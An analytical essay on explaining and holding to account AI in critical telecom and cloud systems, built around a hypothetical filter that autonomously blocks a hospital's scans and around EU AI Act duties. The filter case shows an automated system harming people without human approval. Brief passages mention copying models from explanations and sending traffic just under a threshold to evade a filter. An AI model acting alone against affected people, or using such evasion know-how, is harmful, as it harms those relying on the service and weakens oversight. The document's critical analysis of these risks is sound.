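# Explanations as tools of transparency and accountability in critical ICT systems that use AI

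## Critical ICT systems, and what it means to explain one that uses AI

Information and communication technology (ICT) systems carry, store and process data on behalf of other activities. An ICT system is critical when its failure would disrupt essential services such as medical care, payments or emergency calls. Operators, the organisations that run these systems and answer for them, now use artificial intelligence to spot faults, suggest repairs and sometimes carry them out. When an automated action cuts off a customer, several people will want to know why, and they will want different information. Even a good explanation does not settle whether anyone has to answer for what happened.

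A system is critical because of what depends on it, whatever technology it uses. A telecom network is critical because ambulance dispatch and hospital links run over it. Cloud data centres, which house the servers that providers rent out, are critical because many organisations keep their records and applications on the same few platforms. The domain name system translates names, such as a hospital's web address, into the numeric addresses that computers need. If it fails, nobody can reach the hospital's servers, even if they are running perfectly. Security monitoring differs slightly because it watches other systems for signs of attack. It can do harm either by missing an intrusion or by blocking legitimate traffic. A system can be critical in this practical sense without appearing on a statutory list of critical infrastructure.

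In critical ICT systems, the component that looks worst is often not the one at fault, even when no AI is involved, because faults spread from one component to another. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the running of cloud services, gives an example. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a memory cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up and the program stalls while it clears space. Payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the retries add traffic until response times miss the operator's target. An engineer then receives an alert about slow responses. A restart would help only for a while, whereas rolling back the release would remove the fault. AI adds something more to explain, because an automated repair also changes the system and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, could itself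 lead to a failure.

### Four levels of authority

How much there is to explain depends on what the operator lets the AI do.

At the first level, the AI raises an alert and people do the rest. Verizon, a large US operator, plans to test and deploy a "Cell Anomaly Detector" for its radio network, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)*. In the cloud, Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes a read-only setting for agents that monitor but never act.

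At the second level, the AI recommends a change. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a DevOps Agent that starts investigating when an incident comes in. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent goes through measurements, logs, code changes and deployment history, names a root cause and proposes a plan to fix it.

At the third level, the AI makes the change after a person approves it. Microsoft's *Run modes* gives the example of an agent that finds a web application running slowly for lack of memory. The agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for an administrator to press "Approve" or "Deny".

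At the fourth level, the AI acts alone. The same Microsoft agent, in its autonomous mode, restarts the application and reports afterwards. According to TelecomTV, Verizon already uses its own application to hand over fixed wireless connections between radio technologies without manual intervention.

These levels depend on how a product is configured, so its name is a poor guide to them. The AWS agent could only read and recommend until 25 August 2026, when it gained permission to make changes (Takayama, 2026, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*). Microsoft recommends approval mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, but new incident response plans for its agent default to autonomous mode. Even in approval mode, the agent can send emails or query outside data sources without asking, because the mode covers only operations on Microsoft's own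 cloud infrastructure. An auditor therefore needs to know which mode each response plan is in, and since when.

An agent's authority also tends to grow. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to autonomous mode. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) describes a similar path at the French operator Orange, from assisting people to recommending actions to acting within set boundaries. Two weeks of approvals show that the engineers agreed with the agent, but they are weaker evidence that the repairs were right or that anyone read the proposals closely in the middle of the night.

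Telecom operators have their own scale for network autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5 and comes from the industry body TM Forum. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* lists the five tasks it scores: awareness, analysis, decision, execution, and the intent that sets the goal. At Level 4, the system handles the first four, and people still share in setting the goal. Even at Level 1, the system shares in execution while people handle analysis and decision, according to the version of the scale that iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces from a telecom specification. In IBM's survey of telecom providers, *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6% rated themselves as having reached Level 4, and 22% expected to reach it within three years.

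Vendors are selling systems at the fourth level, but the published evidence for the higher levels is thin. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classed each by the authority it exercised when its makers evaluated it. Fourteen only advised, six could also choose their own queries but not make changes, and two could make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison showing that services recovered better in production. On security monitoring, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical.

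### Transparency, explanation and three kinds of model

Transparency is the availability of information about how a system was built, how it works and how people use it. An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output or took an action, fitted to the recipient's question. A system can easily be transparent without providing an explanation. AWS states that its agent keeps journals of every reasoning step and action, and that these create "complete transparency" into its decision-making. Even if this is true, an engineer with a question still has to find the answer in the journals, and the journals cannot by themselves establish that the recorded reasoning produced the action. In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Guy Lupo of TM Forum warns that logs may not be enough, because operators have to be able to reconstruct a decision as well as know that an event occurred.

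A model is interpretable if a trained person can read and follow its decision procedure, for example a short list of rules. It is opaque if the procedure is too complex to follow or is withheld from the person who needs it. A vendor's filter may consist of twenty simple rules, but if the vendor keeps them secret, the filter is opaque to the operator who has to answer for it. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) counts a model as explainable if it is interpretable by design or if a separate method explains it after the fact, so an opaque model can still be explainable.

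An operator cannot tell from either property whether to rely on the model. A rule that blocks any customer who sends more than fifty gigabytes overnight is easy to read, but it would cut off businesses that run large backups at night. A model is credible if there is checkable evidence that it performs well, and for reasons that will hold in use. Zhao and colleagues grade such evidence from weakest to strongest: a bare concept, a benchmark, a replay of past incidents, a deployment or user study, and a controlled comparison in production. They note that deployment shows that people use a system, not that it improved outcomes, and the same limit applies to a vendor's list of customers. Many operators could not produce much evidence of any grade. TelecomTV reports that in a survey TM Forum conducted with IBM, 72% of communication service providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14%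 could substantiate it.

### A filter blocks a hospital

A hypothetical case illustrates these terms. A telecom operator buys a traffic filter from a vendor and lets it act without human approval. The filter scores how closely each customer's outgoing traffic resembles data theft and blocks anything above a threshold the operator has set. At two in the morning, a hospital starts sending a large batch of scans to an outside radiology service that reads them overnight. The filter blocks the connection, and the emergency department gets no readings for forty minutes, until an engineer at the operator lifts the block manually.

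There are three things to explain here. The first is the single decision, meaning what in this traffic pushed the score over the threshold. The second is the model as a whole, including which inputs the filter uses, which patterns raise the score, and for which kinds of customer it works badly. The third is the organisational process around the model, including who chose the filter and on what tests, who set the threshold, and who decided that it could cut off a hospital without asking anyone. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* likewise separates the rationale behind a result from the processes behind its production and use, and calls for competent people to explain both in plain language. The process is easy to neglect because most technical work on explanation concerns models. But people who depend on a model want to know much more than why it produced its last output. Carnegie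 Mellon University's *Transparency and Accountability* recounts a study in which radiologists said what they would want to know before trusting a cancer prognosis tool. They asked how it compared with human experts, what data it had learned from and where it was too sensitive, none of which an explanation of one prediction would have told them.

In the hospital case the questions would run roughly as follows.

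- The engineer on shift would ask which traffic the filter has blocked and on what grounds, whether it is safe to release, and whether the filter will block it again in ten minutes. An answer that takes an hour is no use.
- The hospital would ask why its scans looked like theft, what else the block held up, whether it will happen tomorrow night, and whether it can do anything to prevent that, such as registering the radiology service in advance. It would also want to know whom to complain to.
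- The regulator would ask who allowed the filter to act alone on a hospital's line, what tests came first, whether those tests included hospital traffic, how many other customers the filter has wrongly blocked, and what the operator changed afterwards.
- The vendor would ask which version was running, what threshold the operator had chosen, whether this kind of traffic was among the conditions it had tested for, and whether other customers have the same problem. Everyone else will be putting questions to the vendor in turn.

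The engineer's questions are nearly all about the single decision, while the regulator's are nearly all about process. A chart of the inputs that weighed most in the score might satisfy the engineer but be of almost no use to the regulator. For this reason, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) recommends that any requirement for a system to be "explainable" name its audience, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that developers, operators, supervisors and affected people may each need a different explanation of the same model.

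### Accountability

Good answers to all of these questions would still not mean that anyone had been held to account. People use "accountability" loosely, often as a compliment, and Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition, in which an actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court or an audit office, if the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is useful because an auditor can check for each part separately.

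| Part of the relationship | In the hospital case | What has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The operator | A clear record of who runs the filter and answers for it |
| A forum | The regulator | A law, contract or custom that gives someone the role |
| A duty to explain and justify | The operator must account for the block and for letting the filter act alone | The duty comes from outside; an explanation is how the actor meets it |
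| Questions | The regulator asks for test results and earlier complaints | Access to more than the operator chose to offer |
| Judgement | The regulator finds the precautions adequate or inadequate | A standard, and people able to apply it |
| Consequences | A fine, an order to restore human approval, bad publicity | Power, held by the forum or by someone it can turn to |

An explanation of the filter belongs in the third row but does not quite fill it, because Bovens asks the actor to explain and justify their conduct. The conduct here was the operator's decision to let the filter cut off an emergency department based on its score. "The traffic was large, encrypted and sent at night" explains the score but does not justify that decision. The filter cannot be the actor. The Alan Turing Institute describes an "accountability gap" here, because statistical models are not responsible in the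 morally relevant sense and people must answer for them. The operator also cannot simply pass this duty to the vendor. Carnegie Mellon University notes that whoever integrates bought-in components is usually responsible for the whole product, as a car maker is for defective tyres.

The last row of the table has been the most disputed. Some scholars would call a relationship accountable even if it involved only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He chose the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress. The consequences may also come from a third party, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament acts on it. He does not accept transparency as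 a substitute for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it.

Bovens was writing about European public authorities, which differ from private telecom operators, but his definition has since been applied more widely. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reports that Maranke Wieringa's survey of the field found that work on algorithmic accountability typically follows Bovens, with the algorithm as the topic of the explanation and people or organisations still in the role of actor. A more serious limitation for critical systems is that accountability in this sense is retrospective, and a judgement next spring does not restore forty minutes of missing scans. Bovens replies that scrutiny after the fact also serves prevention. The Alan Turing Institute goes further and gives priority to accountability for choices made before a system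 goes live.

Only some of the four parties with questions hold anyone to account. The engineer works for the actor, and the vendor is closer to a second actor, answerable to the operator under their contract. The hospital is a forum if its contract or a complaints procedure lets it demand answers and obtain some remedy when they are bad. Otherwise it is only an audience, and *Five policy uses* adds that transparency does little for people who lack the money or expertise to interpret an explanation and pursue a remedy. An operator could send such a hospital a detailed and accurate account of the score, and the hospital would have no way to act on it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that explainability used uncritically becomes a tool of legitimation, as it would here. The regulator is in nearly the opposite position, because it can judge the operator's conduct without knowing how the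 filter arrived at its score, for example if the records show that the operator switched the filter to act alone without ever testing it on hospital traffic.

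## Why transparent and credible models are asked for, and when other evidence will do

Explanations cost money that an operator could spend on testing, so if a regulator can judge the operator without an explanation of its model, it is fair to ask what explanations are for. People who want them usually offer one of five arguments. Some of these arguments support a demand for credible models rather than explanations, and other evidence can make a model credible.

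### What an explanation adds to testing

The most familiar argument for transparent models is that the stakes are high. Hospitals, banks and emergency services share one network, so a bad automated change can reach all of them, and an operator that runs the same model at a thousand sites can make the same mistake at every site at once. *Two Decades of AI4NETS* (Casas, 2020), a position paper on machine learning in data networks, gives the damage errors can do as one reason operators were slow to adopt it, along with the difficulty of putting firm limits on how badly a trained model could perform. High stakes justify more evidence before a model goes live, but a stress test or a gradual rollout might supply it better than an explanation would. Explanations help more after a failure, when faults have spread and an engineer sees many symptoms at once. If she knows that the AI moved traffic at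 02:10 because it mistook a broken sensor's readings for congestion, she knows which change to reverse.

An operator is also accountable for the systems it buys, so it has to know something about them. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, who heads data analytics at the firm SPRYFOX, argues that a buyer should be able to say, at least roughly, how the system works, what data it learned from and where its limits lie. Most of this is transparency, which documents can provide. The vendor's test results, however, may not hold on the operator's network, because models tuned to one kind of network often fail in another, a problem Casas describes as very common. The operator can check this by testing the system on its own traffic.

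Courts also do not always need an explanation to award damages. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out that under US product liability law, an injured person can recover damages for a poor design without anyone asking how the maker arrived at it. But testing and liability do not establish whose mistake caused a particular failure. To get the vendor to share the cost or fix the fault, the operator has to show what the model did with the traffic on the night of the failure. This is possible only if someone arranged beforehand to keep the inputs and the model version, since, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, AI systems do not store such information unless they are designed to.

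A model can also pass its tests for bad reasons. Suppose the vendor trained the traffic filter on records from office networks, where the only large transfers at night were thefts. The filter would learn to treat size and hour as signs of theft. If the test records came from the same offices, it would score very well and still block the hospital. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of someone who chooses a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. They may hit on the best move, but nobody should take their advice on the next one. An explanation showing that size and hour dominated the filter's score would have worried a competent engineer before any hospital became a customer. A test on hospital traffic would have exposed the weakness more conclusively, so the explanation is useful here mainly because it suggests running that test. Without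 it, the team might not think to do so, since Debes observes that teams with a good benchmark score tend to stop looking.

Another argument for transparent models is that experts cannot correct a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, concedes that the pattern of errors is sometimes enough to suggest the cause, as when Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light. Explanations ought to help with subtler errors, but he admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change one behaviour of a model without disturbing others. In the studies he reviews, feature attributions (each input's share of the output) and counterfactuals (what would have had to differ for the output to change) also did little or nothing to help people decide whether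 to accept an output. A few studies found that explanations designed for the particular task did help, because they made the output easier to check. Engineers should probably judge any explanation tool by whether it does the same.

People affected by a decision have a claim to answers about their own case that testing cannot provide. Test results describe how a model behaves overall, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that such evidence cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. If the filter is right 999 times in a thousand, the hospital still does not know whether its own case is the exception. With access to the data, it could dispute the facts, for instance by showing that the operator had the wrong address for the radiology service. To dispute the reasoning, Buijsman argues, it would have to know what the reasoning was. Robbins doubts that affected people can do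 much with that knowledge. A loan applicant who hears that her debts are too high for her income cannot tell whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins may well be right about a small shop with no technical staff, but a hospital's network staff are better placed because they know things about the traffic that the operator does not.

### Proof, measurement and explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, treat explanation as one of three ways to hold AI systems to account, alongside theoretical guarantees and empirical evidence. They define an explanation as an account that lets an observer work out how far a given input influenced the output. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases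 led to different decisions.

A guarantee is a proof that a system has some stated property. People trust encryption on this basis and do not ask for explanations of it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call guarantees the gold standard wherever someone can formalise both the problem and the solution completely, which in their view excludes most cases. Empirical evidence is measured performance, such as a record showing that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. It suits tasks where people can define a good outcome exactly and can afford to let some bad outcomes happen in order to count them. It also reveals faults that no single explanation would, such as a bias that appears only across thousands of decisions. Explanation suits problems that nobody has fully specified, where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. (Their summary table also lists,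 as a poor fit for explanation, situations in which other forms of accountability are impossible. This is probably a slip, because their text describes explanation as possibly the only tool available for problems that are hard to formalise.)

They add that demanding explanations can make results worse. A developer may settle for a less accurate model, or a manager may pass over the best option for one that is easier to defend. How often this happens is uncertain. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so an operator who claims one should have to demonstrate it.

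The differences between these tools are easier to see in three ordinary network tasks.

Suppose an AI proposes a routing change to relieve a busy link. Routers forward traffic according to their configuration, so engineers can write down what must remain true after the change, such as that traffic from every hospital can reach the emergency-call centre even if any one link fails. A verification program builds a mathematical model of how the routers would behave under the new configuration. It then either proves that the property holds in every case or returns a case in which it fails, such as a link whose loss would send the traffic round in circles. With forty links, there are forty single failures to check, or 780 pairs if the engineers want to allow for two at once. Nobody has to know why the AI proposed the change, because the proof concerns the change itself. But the model might omit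 a bug in the routers' software. The proof also covers only the properties the engineers wrote down, so they still have to justify that list. For example, a change could keep every hospital reachable, but over a link far too small for the traffic.

An operator should judge a load forecast by measuring its errors. The model predicts how much traffic each mobile mast will carry the next day, and the operator can then check the prediction against the actual traffic. Over some months it can compare the model's errors with those of a crude rule, such as assuming the same traffic as a week earlier. An average can hide a rare but serious error. A model that is 3% out on twenty-nine days and 60% out on the thirtieth has an average error of only 4.9%, but the thirtieth day may be the day of a flood, when everyone calls for help. The operator should therefore measure peaks and emergencies separately,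 and should give underestimates more weight if it uses the forecast to decide when to switch off capacity. It also has to keep measuring because, as Casas warns, the statistical properties of network traffic change constantly. An explanation might help to diagnose the error on the thirtieth day, but a year of recorded errors is a better reason to trust the forecasts.

An operator may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether the traffic behind an intrusion alert was an attack. According to Casas, intrusion detection models are hard to evaluate because labelled examples are scarce and expensive, attacks are rare, and attackers adapt. When attacks are rare, most alerts can be false even if the model scores well in tests. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of them malicious, and the detector catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. It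 is 99.9% accurate, but only nine of its roughly 1,009 alerts are real. The accuracy figure doesn't help an analyst judge a single alert. She needs to know what triggered it so that she can check it against something outside the model, such as whether the destination is a known radiology service or whether the hospital's duty staff started the transfer. The explanation does not prove the alert right or wrong, but without it she would not know what to check first. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for problems very similar to this one.

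### Objections to requiring explanations

Some philosophers think proven performance is enough. Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019, writing about medicine, and Buijsman sets it out in order to answer it. London argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and explain their own decisions imperfectly, so it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard. If an explainable system misses more diagnoses than an opaque one, choosing it harms patients. London confines the argument to fields where people understand the underlying causes poorly.

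Networks fit that description only in part. Engineers designed the routing protocols and know how they work, but nobody knows as much about what customers or attackers will do tomorrow. London's preferred remedy, careful testing, works well for models of customer behaviour because operators can soon compare forecasts with what happened, but it works badly for models of attackers because operators often cannot find out whether the model was right. His argument therefore gives little support to opaque intrusion detectors, even though they might seem an obvious case for it.

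Buijsman replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. A control group without AI was right 55.5% of the time. People advised by a system that was right 86% of the time were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters, who did worse with a more accurate adviser because they made less effort. Both results show that test scores are not enough, but neither shows that explanations would have solved the problem, and Buijsman calls the evidence for that limited. He also assumes that a person makes the final decision. When the filter acts alone, nobody can rely on it too much or too little, so his case rests only on the need to correct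 and contest decisions afterwards.

Robbins objects to requiring that all AI be explainable. He argues that a decision calls for an explanation because it can harm someone, whoever or whatever made it, so such a rule would also cover many harmless uses. When a bank's model flags a card payment as fraud, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, and he sees no reason to demand an explanation from the model. He takes the same view of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By his account, it was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and at worst it would miss a case that the operator would have missed anyway. In a footnote, however, he records the worry that operators may stop listening for what the software has not flagged, and in that case it could do harm. The card example carries over to networks only where someone can confirm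 the traffic as quickly and easily as a cardholder confirms a payment, which the hospital cannot do at two in the morning with scans waiting.

Robbins also objects that a person can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This does not seem to follow, because an analyst can recognise a bad reason for blocking traffic, such as the customer's postcode, without being able to list all the good ones and say how to weigh them.

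A more practical objection is that disclosure can help attackers. Orange, an operator with reasons both to want explanations and to fear them, warns that attackers who understand a model's reasoning can fool it more easily. It adds that researchers have shown how to rebuild a faithful copy of a model from its predictions and explanations. Orange also lists greater exposure to lawsuits and regulators as a risk, though regulators are unlikely to accept that as a reason against disclosure.

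In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) argues from communication theory that much of this conflict is avoidable. People explain what they did by restating it in a way that lets the listener respond, object or ask for more, without giving access to their neurons or private thoughts. A system can likewise produce a useful explanation that differs from the process behind its output, while its internals stay hidden. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the law. Someone can test whether a factor mattered by changing it in the input and watching the output, which reveals no trade secrets.

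The difference between the two accounts matters to an auditor. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to carry on the exchange, so a false explanation could pass. She says that success does not guarantee that people will use the results well. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also require the explanation to correctly predict the system's output when the input changes slightly, which anyone with permission to query the system can check. An operator who tells the hospital that a transfer was blocked because of its size should be able to show that a smaller batch would have gone through.

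Explanations can leak information even when the internals are kept secret. The copying that Orange describes works from explanations, and a thief who learns that the filter blocks transfers above fifty gigabytes can send forty-nine. To reduce these risks, the operator can limit the detail it gives to customers and the number of queries it allows. The risks are a weak reason to refuse a regulator the same detail, because the regulator can receive it in confidence.

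### Deciding when to require an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, there is some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. That reason can be odd inputs, a strange outcome or doubts about the decision-maker's motives. The conditions are matters of degree, so less suspicion is needed to justify an explanation when an injury is serious and can be put right than when it is minor. The third condition is hard to apply to opaque models, because people may be unable to tell that one has made a mistake. Robbins asks how anyone would know that an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan, and a customer may likewise not know that a filter is slowing their traffic. An operator should therefore decide before the system goes live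 when explanations will be needed, by asking the following questions about each kind of action the AI may take.

1. Could the action harm anyone outside the operator, and could somebody use an explanation to reverse it, compensate for it or prevent a repeat? If not, ordinary testing is enough.
2. Can engineers state what must be true after the action, and prove it beforehand? If so, require the proof, along with a justification for the list of properties.
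3. If they cannot, will the right answer emerge soon, and can customers bear the errors that happen in the meantime? If so, require measured performance, with separate figures for the customers and conditions that matter most.
4. If neither proof nor measurement will do, require an explanation that a competent person can check before the action takes effect. If there is no time for that, do not let the AI take the action alone.

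Whatever the answers, any decision that has harmed someone or looks wrong needs an explanation, so the operator has to keep the necessary records from the first day. The hospital filter falls under the last question. The operator could not prove that the traffic was theft and had no quick way to find out, and the block did harm from the first minute. On lines like the hospital's, the operator should have let the filter only raise an alert and left the decision to an engineer who could see what had triggered the alert.

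## Working out which explanations are owed, and to whom

An operator can have good reason to explain an automated decision even when no law requires it. In the European Union, its legal duties depend mostly on whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk and whether the system makes decisions about individual people. The traffic filter that blocked the hospital's scans meets neither condition, so the hospital has little legal claim to an explanation.

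### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. An operator is the deployer of a filter it buys, and both the provider and deployer of a filter it builds for its own network. The Act itself uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so contracts that borrow its wording need careful reading. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

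Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets point 2. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system is high-risk under this point only if the provider intends it as a safety component, its use concerns the listed infrastructure, and the organisation deploying it is a "critical entity" designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

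The draft defines safety components narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a situation that may lead directly to physical harm, by limiting that harm, or by supervising another system that does either. The European Commission gives the example of a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre. The draft excludes systems that manage trouble tickets (records of reported faults), optimise the network or predict its load, as well as systems used solely for cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity example is a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication network and alerts staff to intrusions, but McCann FitzGerald describes the exclusion as applying to critical infrastructure generally.

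For a telecom operator, this excludes nearly all the worrying uses of AI in networks. For example, an agent that restarts services on its own would probably count as optimisation, no matter how important those services are.

Under the critical-entity condition, the same fire-alarm controller can be high-risk in one data centre and unregulated in the next, depending on who runs the building. Operators do not have to tell the AI provider that they are critical entities, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. Withholding this information is sensible for security, but an outsider may have no way to find out whether the high-risk duties apply.

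The July amendment also makes the draft less reliable than it looks. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and similar purposes, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

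If the operator uses its load forecast only to plan equipment purchases, Article 6(1a) seems to settle the matter. If it also uses the forecast to switch off capacity overnight, an underestimate during a flood could leave people unable to call for help, and Article 6(1b) becomes hard to ignore. The traffic filter raises the same problem. The operator's lawyers would reply that Annex III still requires the system to be intended as a safety component, and that a recital to the original Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. However, the system in the Commission's cybersecurity example only alerts people and runs separately from the systems that control the grid, whereas the filter cuts off hospitals by itself. The final guidelines should address this, and until they do, an operator would be unwise to assume that such a filter falls outside the Act.

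Some of the draft's examples are hard to tell apart. The draft treats a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies, because the system then only adds to what the operator knows. Many real products would fit both descriptions. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, objects to examples which suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category, since people may rely too heavily on the AI's output. The objection is not specific to infrastructure, but it seems fair there too, because a night-time approval may prove little.

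The guidelines are still a draft, although the Act required them by 2 February 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's reading. An operator classifying its systems now should record its reasons and revisit them when the final guidelines appear.

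### What high-risk status requires

Four articles matter most for explanations. They mainly serve the operator and the authorities, and give very little to anyone the system affects.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it runs. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the time of each use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for infrastructure. A provider could therefore argue that its fire-alarm controller need only log that it released extinguishing gas at 03:12, and not the sensor readings that led to the release. The operator should specify in its contract that these readings must be logged.

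Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualifier seems to allow a system with no such ability.

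Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. Six months is a short period for accountability, because if someone brings a claim a year later, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law or a contract required it to keep them longer.

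Under Article 26, deployers of Annex III systems that make or help to make decisions about natural persons must inform those persons of the system's use. This duty does not require deployers to explain why the system reached its result.

How transparent a system must be is also unsettled. Technical standards are meant to give providers a recognised way to meet these requirements, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one standard, on quality management. The missing standards were among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

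Many systems may remain exempt even then. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But a private operator could install a fire-alarm controller in November 2027, leave its design alone, and never owe any of these duties. An auditor should therefore ask when each system went live and what has changed since.

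### The exceptions for critical infrastructure

Article 86 is the part of the Act closest to what the hospital wants. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III. If the traffic filter turned out to be a safety component, the operator would take on the duties of a deployer, but the affected patients would still have no right to an explanation under this article.

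Two other articles make similar exceptions for point 2 systems. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most Annex III systems, but it exempts point 2 systems. They have to identify who is likely to be affected and how, and describe the complaint arrangements. Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 49*, point 2 systems go into a national register instead, and the article does not require that register to be public.

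A provider can claim that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 49 then requires the provider to register the system in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure systems (point 2). Read literally, Article 49 has the odd result that a provider must register an infrastructure system in the EU database only if it claims the system is not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald expects few infrastructure systems to qualify for this exemption, so the problem may never matter much.

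The articles give no reasons for the exceptions, but some plausible ones exist. Attackers could use a public register to find out which products protect which kinds of infrastructure, and an explanation of a safety system might help them trigger or bypass it. Most point 2 systems also control equipment. A fire-alarm controller, unlike a credit check, makes no decision about a particular person, so an individual right to an explanation seems inappropriate.

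The security argument is a better reason for confidentiality than for having no duty at all. The Act puts police and border systems in a secure part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and it could have done the same here. The argument is weaker still for the exemption from impact assessments, because deployers send their results to an authority and Article 27 does not require them to publish anything. Article 86(2) already allows EU or national law to restrict the right to an explanation, so legislators could have protected sensitive details without excluding a whole category of systems.

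The argument that these systems do not make decisions about people is stronger, but Article 86 covers only decisions that significantly affect a person, so the exception makes a difference only where that argument fails. For example, a safety system might recommend which district should lose power when a grid is close to collapse, and the operator might follow the recommendation. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home has an obvious interest in knowing why their district was chosen. Exempting infrastructure from an assessment of who might get hurt is much harder to defend than keeping it out of a public database, which is reasonable.

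### Rules that already apply

The rest of EU law does not wait for December 2027, and it does not depend on whether a system is high-risk.

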